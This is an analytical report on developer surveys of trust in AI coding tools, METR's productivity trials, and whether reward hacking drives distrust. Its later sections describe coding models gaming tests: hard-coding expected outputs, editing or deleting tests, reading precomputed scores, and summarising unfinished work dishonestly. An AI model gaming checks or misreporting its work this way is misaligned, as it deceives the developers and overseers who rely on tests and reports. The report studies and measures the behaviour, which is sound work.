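JetBrains' full 2026 report appeared on November 27 and covers 28,945 developers, according to *JetBrains发布2026开发者报告* (2026) (roughly, "JetBrains releases its 2026 developer report"), a brief from the Chinese news site DoNews. The brief reports that 58% of developers had to do extra review of AI-generated code and 46% felt less ownership of their code. DoNews says an AI model wrote the brief, so these figures need checking against the report itself. The 58% figure comes closest to measuring trust, but a developer may review AI code because of a company rule.

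### GitHub asked about benefits

GitHub's 2023 survey is best known for finding that 92% of developers in large US companies used AI coding tools. Shani first describes this as use at work or in personal time, and later as use at work. She adds that 67% used the tools in both settings and 6% only outside work. If the 92% includes those who used them only outside work, 86% used them at work. In the Fortune news report *9 out of 10 developers admitted using A.I. coding tools*, Guzman (2023) wrote that 92% used them "at work and for outside projects", but the figure for use in both settings was 67%.

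Most of the other AI results were about what the tools might do for developers. Among respondents, 70% saw significant benefits, 57% said the tools improved their coding language skills, and 81% expected more collaboration. Shani gives no figure for wrong answers or distrust. The 30% who did not report significant benefits could include non-users, people who saw small benefits, and people who thought the tools made their work worse.

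The 2024 survey came closer to measuring trust by asking about code quality. Daigle reports the shares who saw an improvement, and, except for India, heise online's *AI developer tools* gives the shares who thought AI made quality worse. The table's last column shows the remaining respondents, who presumably saw no difference or were unsure.

| Country | Better code quality | Worse code quality | Remainder |
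|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | 3% | 7% |
| India | 81% | – | – |
| Brazil | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| Germany | 60% | 15% | 25% |

Across equal samples from each country, 73% of respondents saw an improvement, but the shares in the United States and Germany differed by 30 points.

Reports of better code quality also don't measure how accurate the AI's output is. A developer could reject half of a tool's suggestions because they are wrong, use the other half to improve a program, and then report better code while distrusting the tool. Some respondents may also have been describing improvements they expected rather than ones they had seen. Daigle presents the 90% as a perceived increase in quality, but GitHub's *2024 Developer Survey United States* (2024) describes US respondents as the most optimistic about AI's "potential to improve code quality".

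The question on security was more clearly about the future. In each country, 99% to 100% of respondents expected AI coding tools to improve code security. The share expecting a significant improvement ranged from 30% in Germany to 41% in India. Daigle reports these as expectations, but Heise online presents them as advantages that developers had noted.

Such near-unanimity is suspicious. In Brazil, 19% said AI made code quality worse, but at least 99% expected it to make code more secure. If the same people answered both questions, at least 18% of Brazilian respondents held both views. This is possible, but the answer options may have produced the result. If most options were degrees of improvement, a mildly doubtful person would probably have chosen the smallest. Daigle quotes part of the question about employers' policies but not the questions on quality and security, so readers can't check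 what the options were.

Developers' expectations of better security are also weak evidence that the code is secure. Guzman contrasted GitHub's 2023 results with a Stanford University experiment described in a November 2022 paper. People who had an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Models have improved greatly since then, but the experiment shows why opinions about security need checking against the code.

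GitHub's other research from this period, as Daigle and Shani describe it, does not measure trust in accuracy either. It includes a finding of productivity gains of up to 55% with Copilot, work with the consulting firm Accenture on *perceived* code quality, and a study in which 87% said that Copilot saved them mental effort on repetitive tasks.

### Microsoft and Solidity asked about worry and distrust

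*Toward Effective AI Support for Developers*, published in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, reports an April 2023 survey of developers at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The researchers invited 3,000 randomly chosen people in the company's US cloud and AI division, excluding the team that builds Microsoft's AI development tools. They received 791 responses and discarded the 54 that came from managers.

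Random invitations reduce the self-selection that comes with a website banner, but 74% of those invited did not respond, and Microsoft's staff are not very representative of developers in general.

Respondents had to choose one answer from a randomly ordered list when asked, "What worries you the most about integrating AI into your daily workflows?" The most common worry, at 29%, was that AI would be "more gimmicky than helpful". Another 21% chose defects or vulnerabilities in their work, and 10% chose losing their job to automation. One respondent feared answers with "the appearance of correctness", a concern similar to the "almost right" complaint two years later.

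The 21% is close to the 23% who named code quality in the 2025 JetBrains survey, but the questions and respondents were different, so the similarity doesn't mean that worry stayed the same. Both figures make the 66% in Stack Overflow's survey less alarming, because they suggest that far more people have met a problem than consider it their main worry.

The Microsoft survey also asked people to choose up to three tasks they most wanted AI to help with. The top choices were generating tests (44%) and finding defects and other weaknesses in code (42%), while only 25% chose writing or restructuring code. JetBrains found similar enthusiasm for AI-written tests, and in GitHub's 2024 survey 92% of US respondents said their organisation used AI to generate tests at least sometimes. Developers thus want to hand over one of the main checks on AI-written code, which is risky if the AI repeats its mistakes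 in the tests.

Solidity is a programming language for smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that often control money. The Solidity developer survey measured distrust more directly. In its 2025 edition, 88% of 1,095 respondents used AI tools at least monthly and 45% expressed distrust in the output (Solidity, 2026).

Many developers regularly use AI tools whose output they distrust. If the 88% who used AI every month and the 45% who distrusted it are both shares of all respondents, then at least 33% did both, even if the 12% who didn't use it monthly all distrusted it. That is 37.5% of the monthly users. If the survey asked only users about distrust, the share among them is 45%.

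The 45% is almost the same as Stack Overflow's 46% for 2025, but supports it only weakly. Mistakes in smart contracts can be expensive and hard to undo, so developers who write them have particular reason to be suspicious. The results summary also omits the question's wording and any earlier figure, so readers can't tell from it whether distrust rose. Solidity has released the raw answers and plans its next survey for late 2026. If Solidity asks similar respondents the same question then, the results could begin a small but useful trend.

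| Survey | Who answered | Closest question to trust | Does it measure trust in accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetBrains, 2023 | Over 17,000 developers (AI questions) | Lack of trust for security reasons | Partly, as security may mean leaks or unsafe code |
| JetBrains, 2024 | 23,262 developers | None in the highlights | No |
| JetBrains, 2025 | 24,534 developers in the whole survey | Biggest concerns about AI in coding | Indirectly, as it ranks worries |
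| JetBrains, 2026 | Over 15,000 professionals | Share of code written by agents | No, it measures reliance |
| GitHub (Shani), 2023 | 500 US developers at large companies | Benefits of AI tools | No |
| GitHub (Daigle), 2024 | 2,000 people in four countries | Effect on code quality, expected effect on security | Indirectly for quality, hardly at all for security |
| Microsoft (*Toward Effective AI Support for Developers*), 2023 | 737 of its US developers, after exclusions | Biggest worry about using AI at work | Indirectly, through worry about defects |
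| Solidity, 2025 | 1,095 developers | Distrust of AI output | Probably, depending on the wording |

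## Do developers act on their stated trust, and is it accurate?

Developers only partly act on their stated trust. Many who doubt AI-written code don't always check it, and many who read the code carefully let a coding agent run commands they haven't looked at closely. Developers can also badly misjudge how much the tools help them. In a randomized trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. It is less clear whether they misjudge the tools' accuracy as badly.

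### Sonar's 96% and 48%

Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 professional developers in October 2025. Its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) says that 96% don't fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always check it before committing it (adding it to a project's recorded history).

Both figures depend on where Sonar divided a five-step scale. The 96% includes developers who somewhat agreed that they trusted AI code to be correct, and excludes only the 4% who "completely" agreed. Few developers would completely agree with that statement about a colleague's code either. The 48% likewise leaves out the 27% who somewhat agreed that they always checked.

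Counting everyone who agreed at all that they always check the code narrows the gap between distrust and checking, but 25% of respondents still did not claim to always check. People who fully trusted the code can account for at most 4 of those 25 percentage points, so at least 21% of respondents neither fully trusted it nor claimed to always check it. The true share may be higher, because checking is part of the job and people tend to overstate how well they do it.

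ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* reported in its headline that nearly half of developers "don't check" AI-generated code. Developers who don't check every time may still check sometimes, and 95% of Sonar's respondents spent at least some effort reviewing, testing and correcting AI output. The headline also gives the effort of review as the reason for skipping it. In Sonar's report, 38% found AI code harder to review than a colleague's and 27% found it easier, but these figures don't show why developers skip checks.

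Sonar benefits if companies worry about unchecked code, and it claims right after these figures that users of its product are 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI-generated code.

### Careful with code, careless with commands

Users of coding agents need to check the agents' actions as well as their code. Agents ask permission to run commands, read files or connect to the internet, and these actions can delete data or expose passwords without leaving a trace in the finished code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents about checking both code and actions.

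About half (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. People aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve actions without close review (70%, against 43% of those who knew of none). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could matter because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and grow tired of the prompts.

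These are self-reports from a small sample. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of the 583 questionnaires they received, most because people finished implausibly fast. They offered $6 for a valid response, which may have attracted some careless answers.

Usage records also suggest that people review some requests more carefully than others. Anthropic's 2026 product announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. An earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, found that less experienced users had every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of their sessions, and that the share rose with experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may be supervising its work overall instead of approving each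 step.

### What usage logs can and can't show

Logs of accepted suggestions are the most common measure of what developers do with AI code. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) reports that developers at the data company ZoomInfo accepted only about a third of GitHub Copilot's suggestions. This figure isn't comparable to the 33% of respondents who trusted AI in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, because it is a share of suggestions rather than of people. A developer may also reject a correct suggestion because it isn't what they had in mind.

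Developers also don't always keep the suggestions they accept. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, cite research in which developers later deleted 18% of the AI code they had accepted and heavily rewrote another 7%. They may accept code simply because that is the easiest way to get it into the editor and try it. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) notes that programmers often prefer to get code from a chat window, where acceptance is harder to count.

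Experienced developers trust AI less than other working developers do, according to Stack Overflow, but they may accept its code more often. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, whom LeadDev names as the study's author, analysed logs from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents*, an extra 6.6 years of work experience went with a 6% higher rate of accepting the agent's code. Both results could be right if experienced developers doubt AI in general but are better at choosing and describing tasks it can handle.

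Sarkar also found that once the agent became Cursor's default, organisations merged 39% more code each week, relative to organisations without access. The share of merged code they later reversed did not change significantly over six months. This is mildly reassuring about the quality of the accepted code, though teams reverse only the mistakes they notice.

Sergeyuk and colleagues, several of whom work at JetBrains, compared what developers do with what they perceive. They used logs from October 2022 to October 2024 for 400 regular users of JetBrains' AI assistant and 400 people who never used it. They also surveyed 62 developers who used AI tools.

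| | Survey of AI users | Monthly trend in logs: AI users | Monthly trend in logs: non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of code typed | 82% felt more productive | +587 characters | +75 characters |
| Editing and deleting | 50% saw no change, 44% an increase | +102 deletions | +7.6 deletions |
| Switching back to the editor from other windows | 53% saw no change, 26% an increase | +6.4 switches | −7.6 switches |

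Some of the extra deleting reflects extra typing. But for every 100-character increase in monthly typing, deletions rose by about 17 among AI users and 10 among non-users, so AI users seem to have discarded or corrected relatively more. Half of those surveyed had noticed no change in their editing, perhaps because the change was gradual.

However, the survey and the logs covered different people, so the data can't show whether a particular developer misjudged their own habits. Some "non-users" may also have used ChatGPT in a browser, which the logs would not record.

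Logs also record whether a developer accepted the code, but not whether they read it. Interviews provide a little evidence on this. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) said they looked less closely at software they were building from scratch, and one was content to let the agent "just run wild". They may have done so because new software has little existing code to break, rather than because they thought the agent was accurate.

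### Feeling faster while working slower

The best evidence on whether developers judge AI tools correctly concerns speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial run between February and June 2025 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The 16 developers in the trial worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average.

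Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes a reviewer requested. METR paid them $150 an hour.

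They finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR compared average times after adjusting for each task's forecast difficulty. The last column below applies each percentage to a task that would take an hour without AI.

| | Effect of allowing AI on time | A one-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
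| Forecast by the developers | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Developers' misjudgement of AI's effect is harder to dismiss. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they were wrong about how AI would affect those times, and their views barely changed after weeks of using it.

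The developers mistakenly thought Cursor was saving them time, even though they distrusted its output and evidently saw many of its faults. They accepted fewer than 44% of the code changes it generated, and 75% said they read every line of AI code. All of them had to modify the code, and 56% often made major changes.

Checking AI output can explain only part of the slowdown. In the screen recordings METR analysed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output when AI was allowed. That is a little over six minutes of the 71-minute task in the table, which took eleven minutes longer than without AI. Developers also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and doing nothing visible on screen.

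The result applies to one setting and to the tools of early 2025. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and their developers had a lot of knowledge that the AI lacked. Becker and colleagues say the trial doesn't show that AI slows down most developers. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant warned that people still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake. He also said he had kept important or daunting tasks out of the trial because he didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

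### Why the follow-up could not settle it

That habit became a serious problem in METR's second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% among the returning developers and by 4% among the new ones. Both confidence intervals include no effect, ranging from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

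METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because they leave out some developers and tasks. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they left out some tasks for the same reason. One completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction. Some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while waiting, so it was hard to measure how long each task took.

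The missing tasks are probably those on which AI helps most, so the measured savings are likely to be too low. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates an overall speed-up of 6%, rising to about 20% under deliberately AI-favourable assumptions about the missing developers and tasks.

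METR mentions that some developers reported very high speed-ups but doesn't give an average, so the follow-up can't show whether developers still overestimated their gains in late 2025.

In a separate, later survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of the value they produced, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the question. The difference makes sense if AI encourages people to do quick tasks that aren't very important, such as building unnecessary dashboards.

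METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

MIT Sloan describes research on over 100,000 GitHub developers in which using three kinds of AI tools together was associated with 180% more coding activity, but no matching increase in finished products. Developers who judge their speed by how much code appears could easily overestimate the benefit of these tools. The 85% in DORA's survey who felt more productive may have done the same.

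### Do developers trust the right answers?

Developers who misjudge their own speed may also misjudge the accuracy of AI tools, but they should get better feedback about accuracy. They often discover a wrong answer when the program fails. To know how much time AI saved, they would have to do the same task with and without it, and forget the first attempt in between. However, developers who never discover the mistakes they accepted will overestimate the tool's accuracy.

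To measure calibration fully, researchers have to see which answers people believe, not just compare overall trust with overall reliability. Suppose a tool gives 100 answers, of which 70 are correct. One developer accepts 70 at random, on average 49 correct and 21 wrong. Another accepts 65 correct and 5 wrong. Both accept 70%, which matches the tool's success rate, but only the second can tell correct answers from wrong ones.

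Studies have found that some developers trust AI-generated code too much and others too little. *Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments* (2025), a research review, describes users who overestimated the code's reliability and others who rejected correct code because it was complex or poorly explained. The studies it cites for these two findings, like the Stanford experiment on false confidence in code security, date from 2022, when the tools were much weaker, and can't be used to estimate how common either error is with today's agents.

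The review also reports a possible remedy, live programming, in which the editor continuously shows what the code does as it runs. This reduced both kinds of error by making the code easier to check. Developers could see a wrong result without working through every line, so they did not have to decide in advance whether to trust the tool.

### When it makes sense to use a tool you distrust

Low trust and heavy use can go together quite rationally if checking is cheap. Suppose a function takes 30 minutes to write by hand. Asking an AI tool for it takes 2 minutes, and checking the answer takes *c* minutes. The tool is right with probability *p*. If it is wrong, the developer discards its answer and writes the function by hand. The average time with AI is then

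2 + *c* + (1 − *p*) × 30

| Chance the tool is right | Time to check | Average time with AI | Compared with 30 minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 5 minutes saved |
| 40% | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 10 minutes lost |
| 90% | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes saved |
| 90% | 20 minutes | 25 minutes | 5 minutes saved |

A developer in the first row expects the tool to be wrong more often than not, and would reasonably report distrust in a survey. They still save as much time as the developer in the last row, who uses a far more accurate tool but needs 20 minutes to check each answer. The 48% who told Stack Overflow in 2026 that they trusted AI output when it was easy to verify may have been considering checking time as well as accuracy.

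Checking an agent's code can take more work than it first appears. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* said that whenever an agent fixed a mistake, they had to review the code again, because the fix might have changed something else. They also felt increasingly distant from code they had not written, which made even simple faults harder to find. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

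*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that people rely on AI more when its output is harder to check. Finding an easier check or doing the work by hand would be more sensible, but skipping the check saves time immediately, while the consequences of a mistake come later and may fall on someone else. High reliance can therefore mean that checking is difficult rather than that trust is high.

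The example also assumes that the check catches every mistake. Suppose the five-minute check of the 40%-reliable tool misses one wrong answer in ten. Then 6% of all answers are undetected mistakes, and using the tool still saves time on average if each takes less than about 113 minutes to fix later. If the check misses half of the wrong answers, that limit falls to about 47 minutes. A quick check, such as running the tests, makes a distrusted tool worth using only if the check catches most wrong answers.

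## Does distrust follow reward hacking?

Reward hacking probably explains only a little of the rise in distrust. Anthropic had reported test gaming by one of its coding models three months before Stack Overflow's 2025 survey opened, so the timing allows for a link. But test gaming can't explain all of the reported jump, because too few respondents used coding agents. DORA also found that low trust became less common in the same year. Test gaming may still account for some of the much smaller loss of trust among people who use AI tools.

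### How often do models game their tests?

AI companies usually publish a system card with each new model, explaining how they tested it and what they found. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from February 2025, reported that the model sometimes wrote code just to pass the tests when it worked as a coding agent. Most often it returned the exact values the tests expected, but it also changed tests to match its code. It typically did this after failing several times to find a general solution, for instance when the tests contradicted each other. Anthropic's user testing had missed the problem because it was rare in normal use.

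Anthropic (2025) included dedicated evaluations of reward hacking in its May system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. One evaluation used impossible tasks for Claude Code. The card gave wrong numbers for these tasks until Anthropic corrected it in September, so figures copied before then are probably wrong.

Outside testers saw similar behaviour in OpenAI's models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) reports that an early version of o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks, and in at least 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. In one case METR asked for a fast program, and o3 wrote one that looked up and returned the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated.

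METR suggests that RE-Bench made cheating more likely because the model could see all the code that calculated its score, though the problems were also harder. Both rates may be too low, because each of METR's two detection methods missed cheats that the other caught. On one research task, telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people who tried its tasks, although they had a financial incentive to score well.

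*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, October 2025) measured the behaviour more systematically. The researchers changed the tests in two established sets of programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. If the instructions are to write a function that adds two numbers, for example, a changed test might require 2 plus 2 to equal 5. A program that follows the instructions then fails, so a model can pass only by cheating. The researchers told the models to stop and report any faulty test, so the ideal pass rate is zero.

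GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, cheated on 76% of tasks based on real bugs in open-source software when one test was changed to be wrong. On short, self-contained programming problems changed in the same way, it cheated on only 2.9%. The rates also depended heavily on the setup. When the short problems had tests that contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction and 1% under a strict one. On the real bugs, giving it a way to hand the task back to a person cut its rate from 54% to 9%. The same model can therefore game tests often in one product and rarely in another.

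Newer Claude models appear to reward hack less. *Reward Hacking*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, gives Mythos Preview a hacking rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. When the models were told not to hack, the rates were 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

| Model | Situation | Could it pass honestly? | Rate of reward hacking |
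|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Normal use | Usually | Too rare for user testing to find |
| o3, early version | HCAST software tasks | Yes | 0.7% |
| o3, early version | RE-Bench research problems | Yes | Over 30% |
| GPT-5 | Short problems, one wrong test | No | 2.9% |
| GPT-5 | Real bugs, contradictory tests | No | 54% |
| GPT-5 | Real bugs, one wrong test | No | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's impossible problems | No | 45% |
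| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's impossible problems | No | 37.5% |

Most of the high rates come from tasks that researchers built to provoke cheating, so they are weak evidence of how often models cheat in ordinary work. If one ordinary task in 100 had a test that contradicted the request, and a model cheated on 54% of those tasks and on no others, it would cheat on about 0.5% of all its tasks.

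Anthropic's public summaries for the models of autumn 2026 give more information about honesty than about test gaming. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which another model checked for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including claiming to have finished a task that was not done. Sonnet 5.5 did better than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, on all but the one concerning political and social topics. Anthropic also asked models to summarise records of training sessions in which Claude had hidden code changes from the automated grader. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time.

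That last figure measures how often a model discloses its cheating, not how often it cheats. The same is true of the drop that Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports in the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6% for Claude Fable 5.

Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, reported "record cheating" when the security company Endor Labs tested that model on 200 tasks that involved fixing real security flaws. This makes a steady decline across all kinds of reward hacking less certain. It doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's results, though, because cheating on such tasks could include other shortcuts, such as copying a published fix.

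### Did distrust rise when these models arrived?

If test gaming drove distrust, distrust should have risen after the affected models came out, and different surveys should have detected the rise.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 and o3 in April, before Stack Overflow began collecting survey answers on May 29. Distrust was 46% in that survey, up from 30% a year earlier, so the timing is consistent with distrust following reward hacking. However, much of the rise probably came from including people who don't use AI tools, who would rarely have seen a model game a test.

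DORA started its 2025 survey in June, also after both models had come out. It found that the share of people with little or no trust in AI output had fallen from 39% to 30%, whereas the only other available trend shows distrust rising. DORA's question no longer referred specifically to code, so the survey might have missed some loss of trust in code, but widespread alarm about test gaming should still have affected the answers.

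Developers' opinions of particular models don't fit the theory well either. Waters reported that Claude Sonnet was the most admired AI model in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, which means roughly that 67.5% of the people who had used it wanted to keep using it. The label apparently covered several versions of Sonnet, so the figure doesn't isolate opinions of the 3.7 version. People may also want to keep using a model they don't trust if its rivals are worse. Still, Sonnet's users seemed happier than those of any other model, even though Anthropic had publicly described test gaming in this family of models.

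### Do agent users trust AI less?

Autocomplete only suggests code, while an agent can also run and edit tests. If test gaming were a major cause of distrust, agent users should distrust AI more than people who use only autocomplete.

Stack Overflow asked about both in 2025. It found that 31% of respondents used agents at work and another 13.8% used AI only in copilot or autocomplete mode. It didn't publish trust separately for these groups, but the size of the groups limits how much agents can explain. Suppose distrust rose only among agent users and stayed at its 2024 level of 30.4% for everyone else. To bring the total to about 46%, roughly 80% of agent users would have had to distrust AI:

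0.69 × 30.4 + 0.31 × 80 = 45.8

That is hard to believe, because 49% of daily AI users said they trusted its accuracy. About 69% of respondents who rated the effects of agents agreed that agents had made them more productive, though people can find a tool useful without trusting it.

Among AI users, trust probably fell by a smaller amount, one to five points. About 39% of them used agents (31 divided by 78.5), so if agent users alone caused the fall, their trust would have had to drop by about 3 to 13 points. Test gaming could have contributed to a drop of that size, as could any other problem with agents.

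Many respondents also did little testing with AI. Stack Overflow asked them whether they already used AI for each of 13 tasks, planned to, or had no plans to. The published percentages have a different base for each answer, but multiplying each percentage by its base gives the number of people. About 7,800 of some 30,000 people (26%) already used AI to test code, compared with 47% who used it to write code. Some of those who used AI only to write code may have had tests changed too, since an agent can edit tests without being asked.

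The other available evidence suggests that agent users are, if anything, more trusting. In the survey of 237 people on how developers divide work with coding agents, trust rose with use. Stack Overflow's April 2026 survey found daily agent users somewhat less worried than others. But these comparisons have a serious weakness, because a developer who catches an agent deleting tests may stop using agents and then be counted as a distrustful non-user. Agents could therefore be reducing trust even if their remaining users trust them more than other developers do.

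Stack Overflow's 2025 survey asked the same people about agents and trust, so its public response data should allow a direct comparison of agent users with autocomplete users. If agent users are clearly more distrustful, even though the most disappointed had probably stopped using agents, that would be good evidence of a link between agent use and distrust, but it wouldn't prove that test gaming was the reason.

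### Did distrust fall when test gaming did?

Developers will probably regain some trust in a tool that games fewer tests. Stack Overflow replaced its trust question in 2026, so the best substitutes are its questions about favourability and about worries over agents.

The two survey measures give conflicting results. The share of respondents who strongly agreed that they were concerned about the accuracy of agents fell from 57% in 2025 to 47% in April 2026. This is consistent with less test gaming, but equally consistent with fewer ordinary mistakes. Favourability rose slightly in the published results, but probably fell among people who use AI tools.

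Developers may not see less test gaming even if its rate falls, because daily use of agents at work rose from 14% to 37% in less than a year. In the main 2026 survey, Stack Overflow found that 66% of AI users worked with coding agents. If agents gamed tests half as often per task but 2.6 times as many people used them every day, total incidents among daily users would still rise by about 30%.

Reported distrust could even rise for a while as models become more open about what they have done. If an agent deletes a test and mentions it in its summary, the developer learns of a problem they might otherwise have missed.

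Taken together, the 2026 results neither support the theory nor count strongly against it. The rate of test gaming and the number of people exposed to it changed at the same time, and the surveys didn't measure the effect of either one separately.

### The best case for a link

The strongest argument for a link between reward hacking and distrust is that gaming tests produces code that looks finished but fails later. A developer who chose "almost right, but not quite" could well have been describing such code without knowing that it had gamed the tests.

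A low rate of reward hacking could also affect many developers. Suppose a developer gives an agent ten tasks on each of 20 working days, and the agent games tests in 0.7% of them, the rate METR found on its broader set of tasks. The chance of at least one incident in the month is 1 − 0.993²⁰⁰, or about 75%. METR's tasks are not a sample of everyday work, where the rate may be much lower.

One such incident may also damage trust more than an ordinary bug does. In the model of trust that Baltes and colleagues cite, trust depends on integrity as well as ability, and a tool that changes the test looks dishonest, not just incompetent. METR found some support for that impression. It asked o3 ten times whether a cheat o3 had proposed was what the user wanted, and o3 answered "no" every time. Developers who see an agent cheat like this have good reason to doubt its other reports that a job is done.

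Developers do mention the problem when they can use their own words. Zhong and colleagues quote one whose AI assistant "just casually deleted my test file" when tests failed, and Gene Kim mentioned silently deleted tests in his foreword to DORA's 2025 report. People could also lose trust by reading about reward hacking. On May 26, 2025, three days before Stack Overflow opened its survey, Taucher (2025) posted the reward-hacking section of the Claude 4 system card in a chat forum for users of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. He recommended system cards as a useful source on particular models.

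These examples show that some developers knew about test gaming and disliked it, but they can't establish how common it was, because people rarely post about tests that an agent left alone.

Some kinds of cheating are easier for developers to notice than others. In the *ImpossibleBench* tasks with contradictory tests, Claude models cheated mainly by editing the tests, which a developer can see in the list of changed files. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as writing code that detects a test and handles it differently. METR thought in mid-2025 that most of the cheats it had seen were easy to spot by glancing at the code or trying the program. But in the *ImpossibleBench* tasks based on real bugs, language models asked to look for cheating caught only 42% to 65% of it. If developers don't recognise a cheat, any distrust it causes would look like distrust of ordinary errors.

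### Asking developers directly

The surveys could test the theory much better by asking developers about reward hacking. Stack Overflow's 2025 list of frustrations had no option for altered tests or for false claims that a task was complete, and neither was among the top five concerns that JetBrains reported that year. About 3,650 people wrote in their own frustration on the Stack Overflow survey. Counting how many of them mentioned tests would give a minimum for how many developers had noticed the problem and thought it worth reporting.

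Wu and colleagues didn't ask about tests, but they came somewhat closer by asking about security and privacy problems involving agents. People who knew of such problems were less careful when approving an agent's actions, so learning of an agent's misbehaviour doesn't necessarily make people more careful with it.

A useful survey would ask developers whether, in the past three months, an AI tool had deleted or weakened a test, written code that worked only for the test, or reported unfinished work as finished. It would also ask how often this happened, how they found out, and how much they trust the tool. Asking the same questions about ordinary bugs would show whether bugs or reward hacking are more strongly associated with distrust. Following the same developers over time would be better still, since suspicious developers may look harder for incidents.

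### What else could explain the distrust?

The change of base best explains the headline increase. Among people who use AI tools, trust fell only slightly, and the most obvious alternative explanation to test gaming is ordinary errors, which are almost certainly far more common. If an agent makes ordinary errors in 10% of 200 tasks and games the tests in 0.7%, a developer encounters 20 tasks with errors and one or two with gamed tests. For the two causes to matter equally, each case of gaming would have to damage trust about 14 times as much as an ordinary error. That is possible for a developer who loses a whole test file, but it seems unlikely in a typical case.

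One problem with ordinary errors as an explanation is that models were improving and should have been making fewer of them on any given task. But developers may have responded by giving them harder tasks. Suppose developers give a tool only easy tasks, and it gets 90% of them right. A year later, half of the tasks are hard, and the tool gets 95% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones right. Its overall success rate has fallen to 82.5%, so developers see it fail more often even though it has improved.

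Harder tasks would also lead to more test gaming, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to resort to it after failing to solve a task properly. Distrust and test gaming could then rise together even if neither caused the other. Stack Overflow's survey offers some evidence that developers were giving agents difficult work by 2025, as 49% of those who rated agents agreed that agents helped them solve complex problems. But the survey has no earlier figure, so it can't show that tasks had become harder.

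Employers who require staff to use AI could lower measured trust by turning sceptics into users. Stack Overflow's published 2025 results on AI don't cover such requirements, only bans, with about 28% of respondents agreeing that their company had strict rules against using agents. In its 2026 results, Stack Overflow wrote that everyone "is being asked to get onboard or get left behind". If that is accurate, pressure to use AI may have grown, but we still don't know how much the people under pressure trust the tools.

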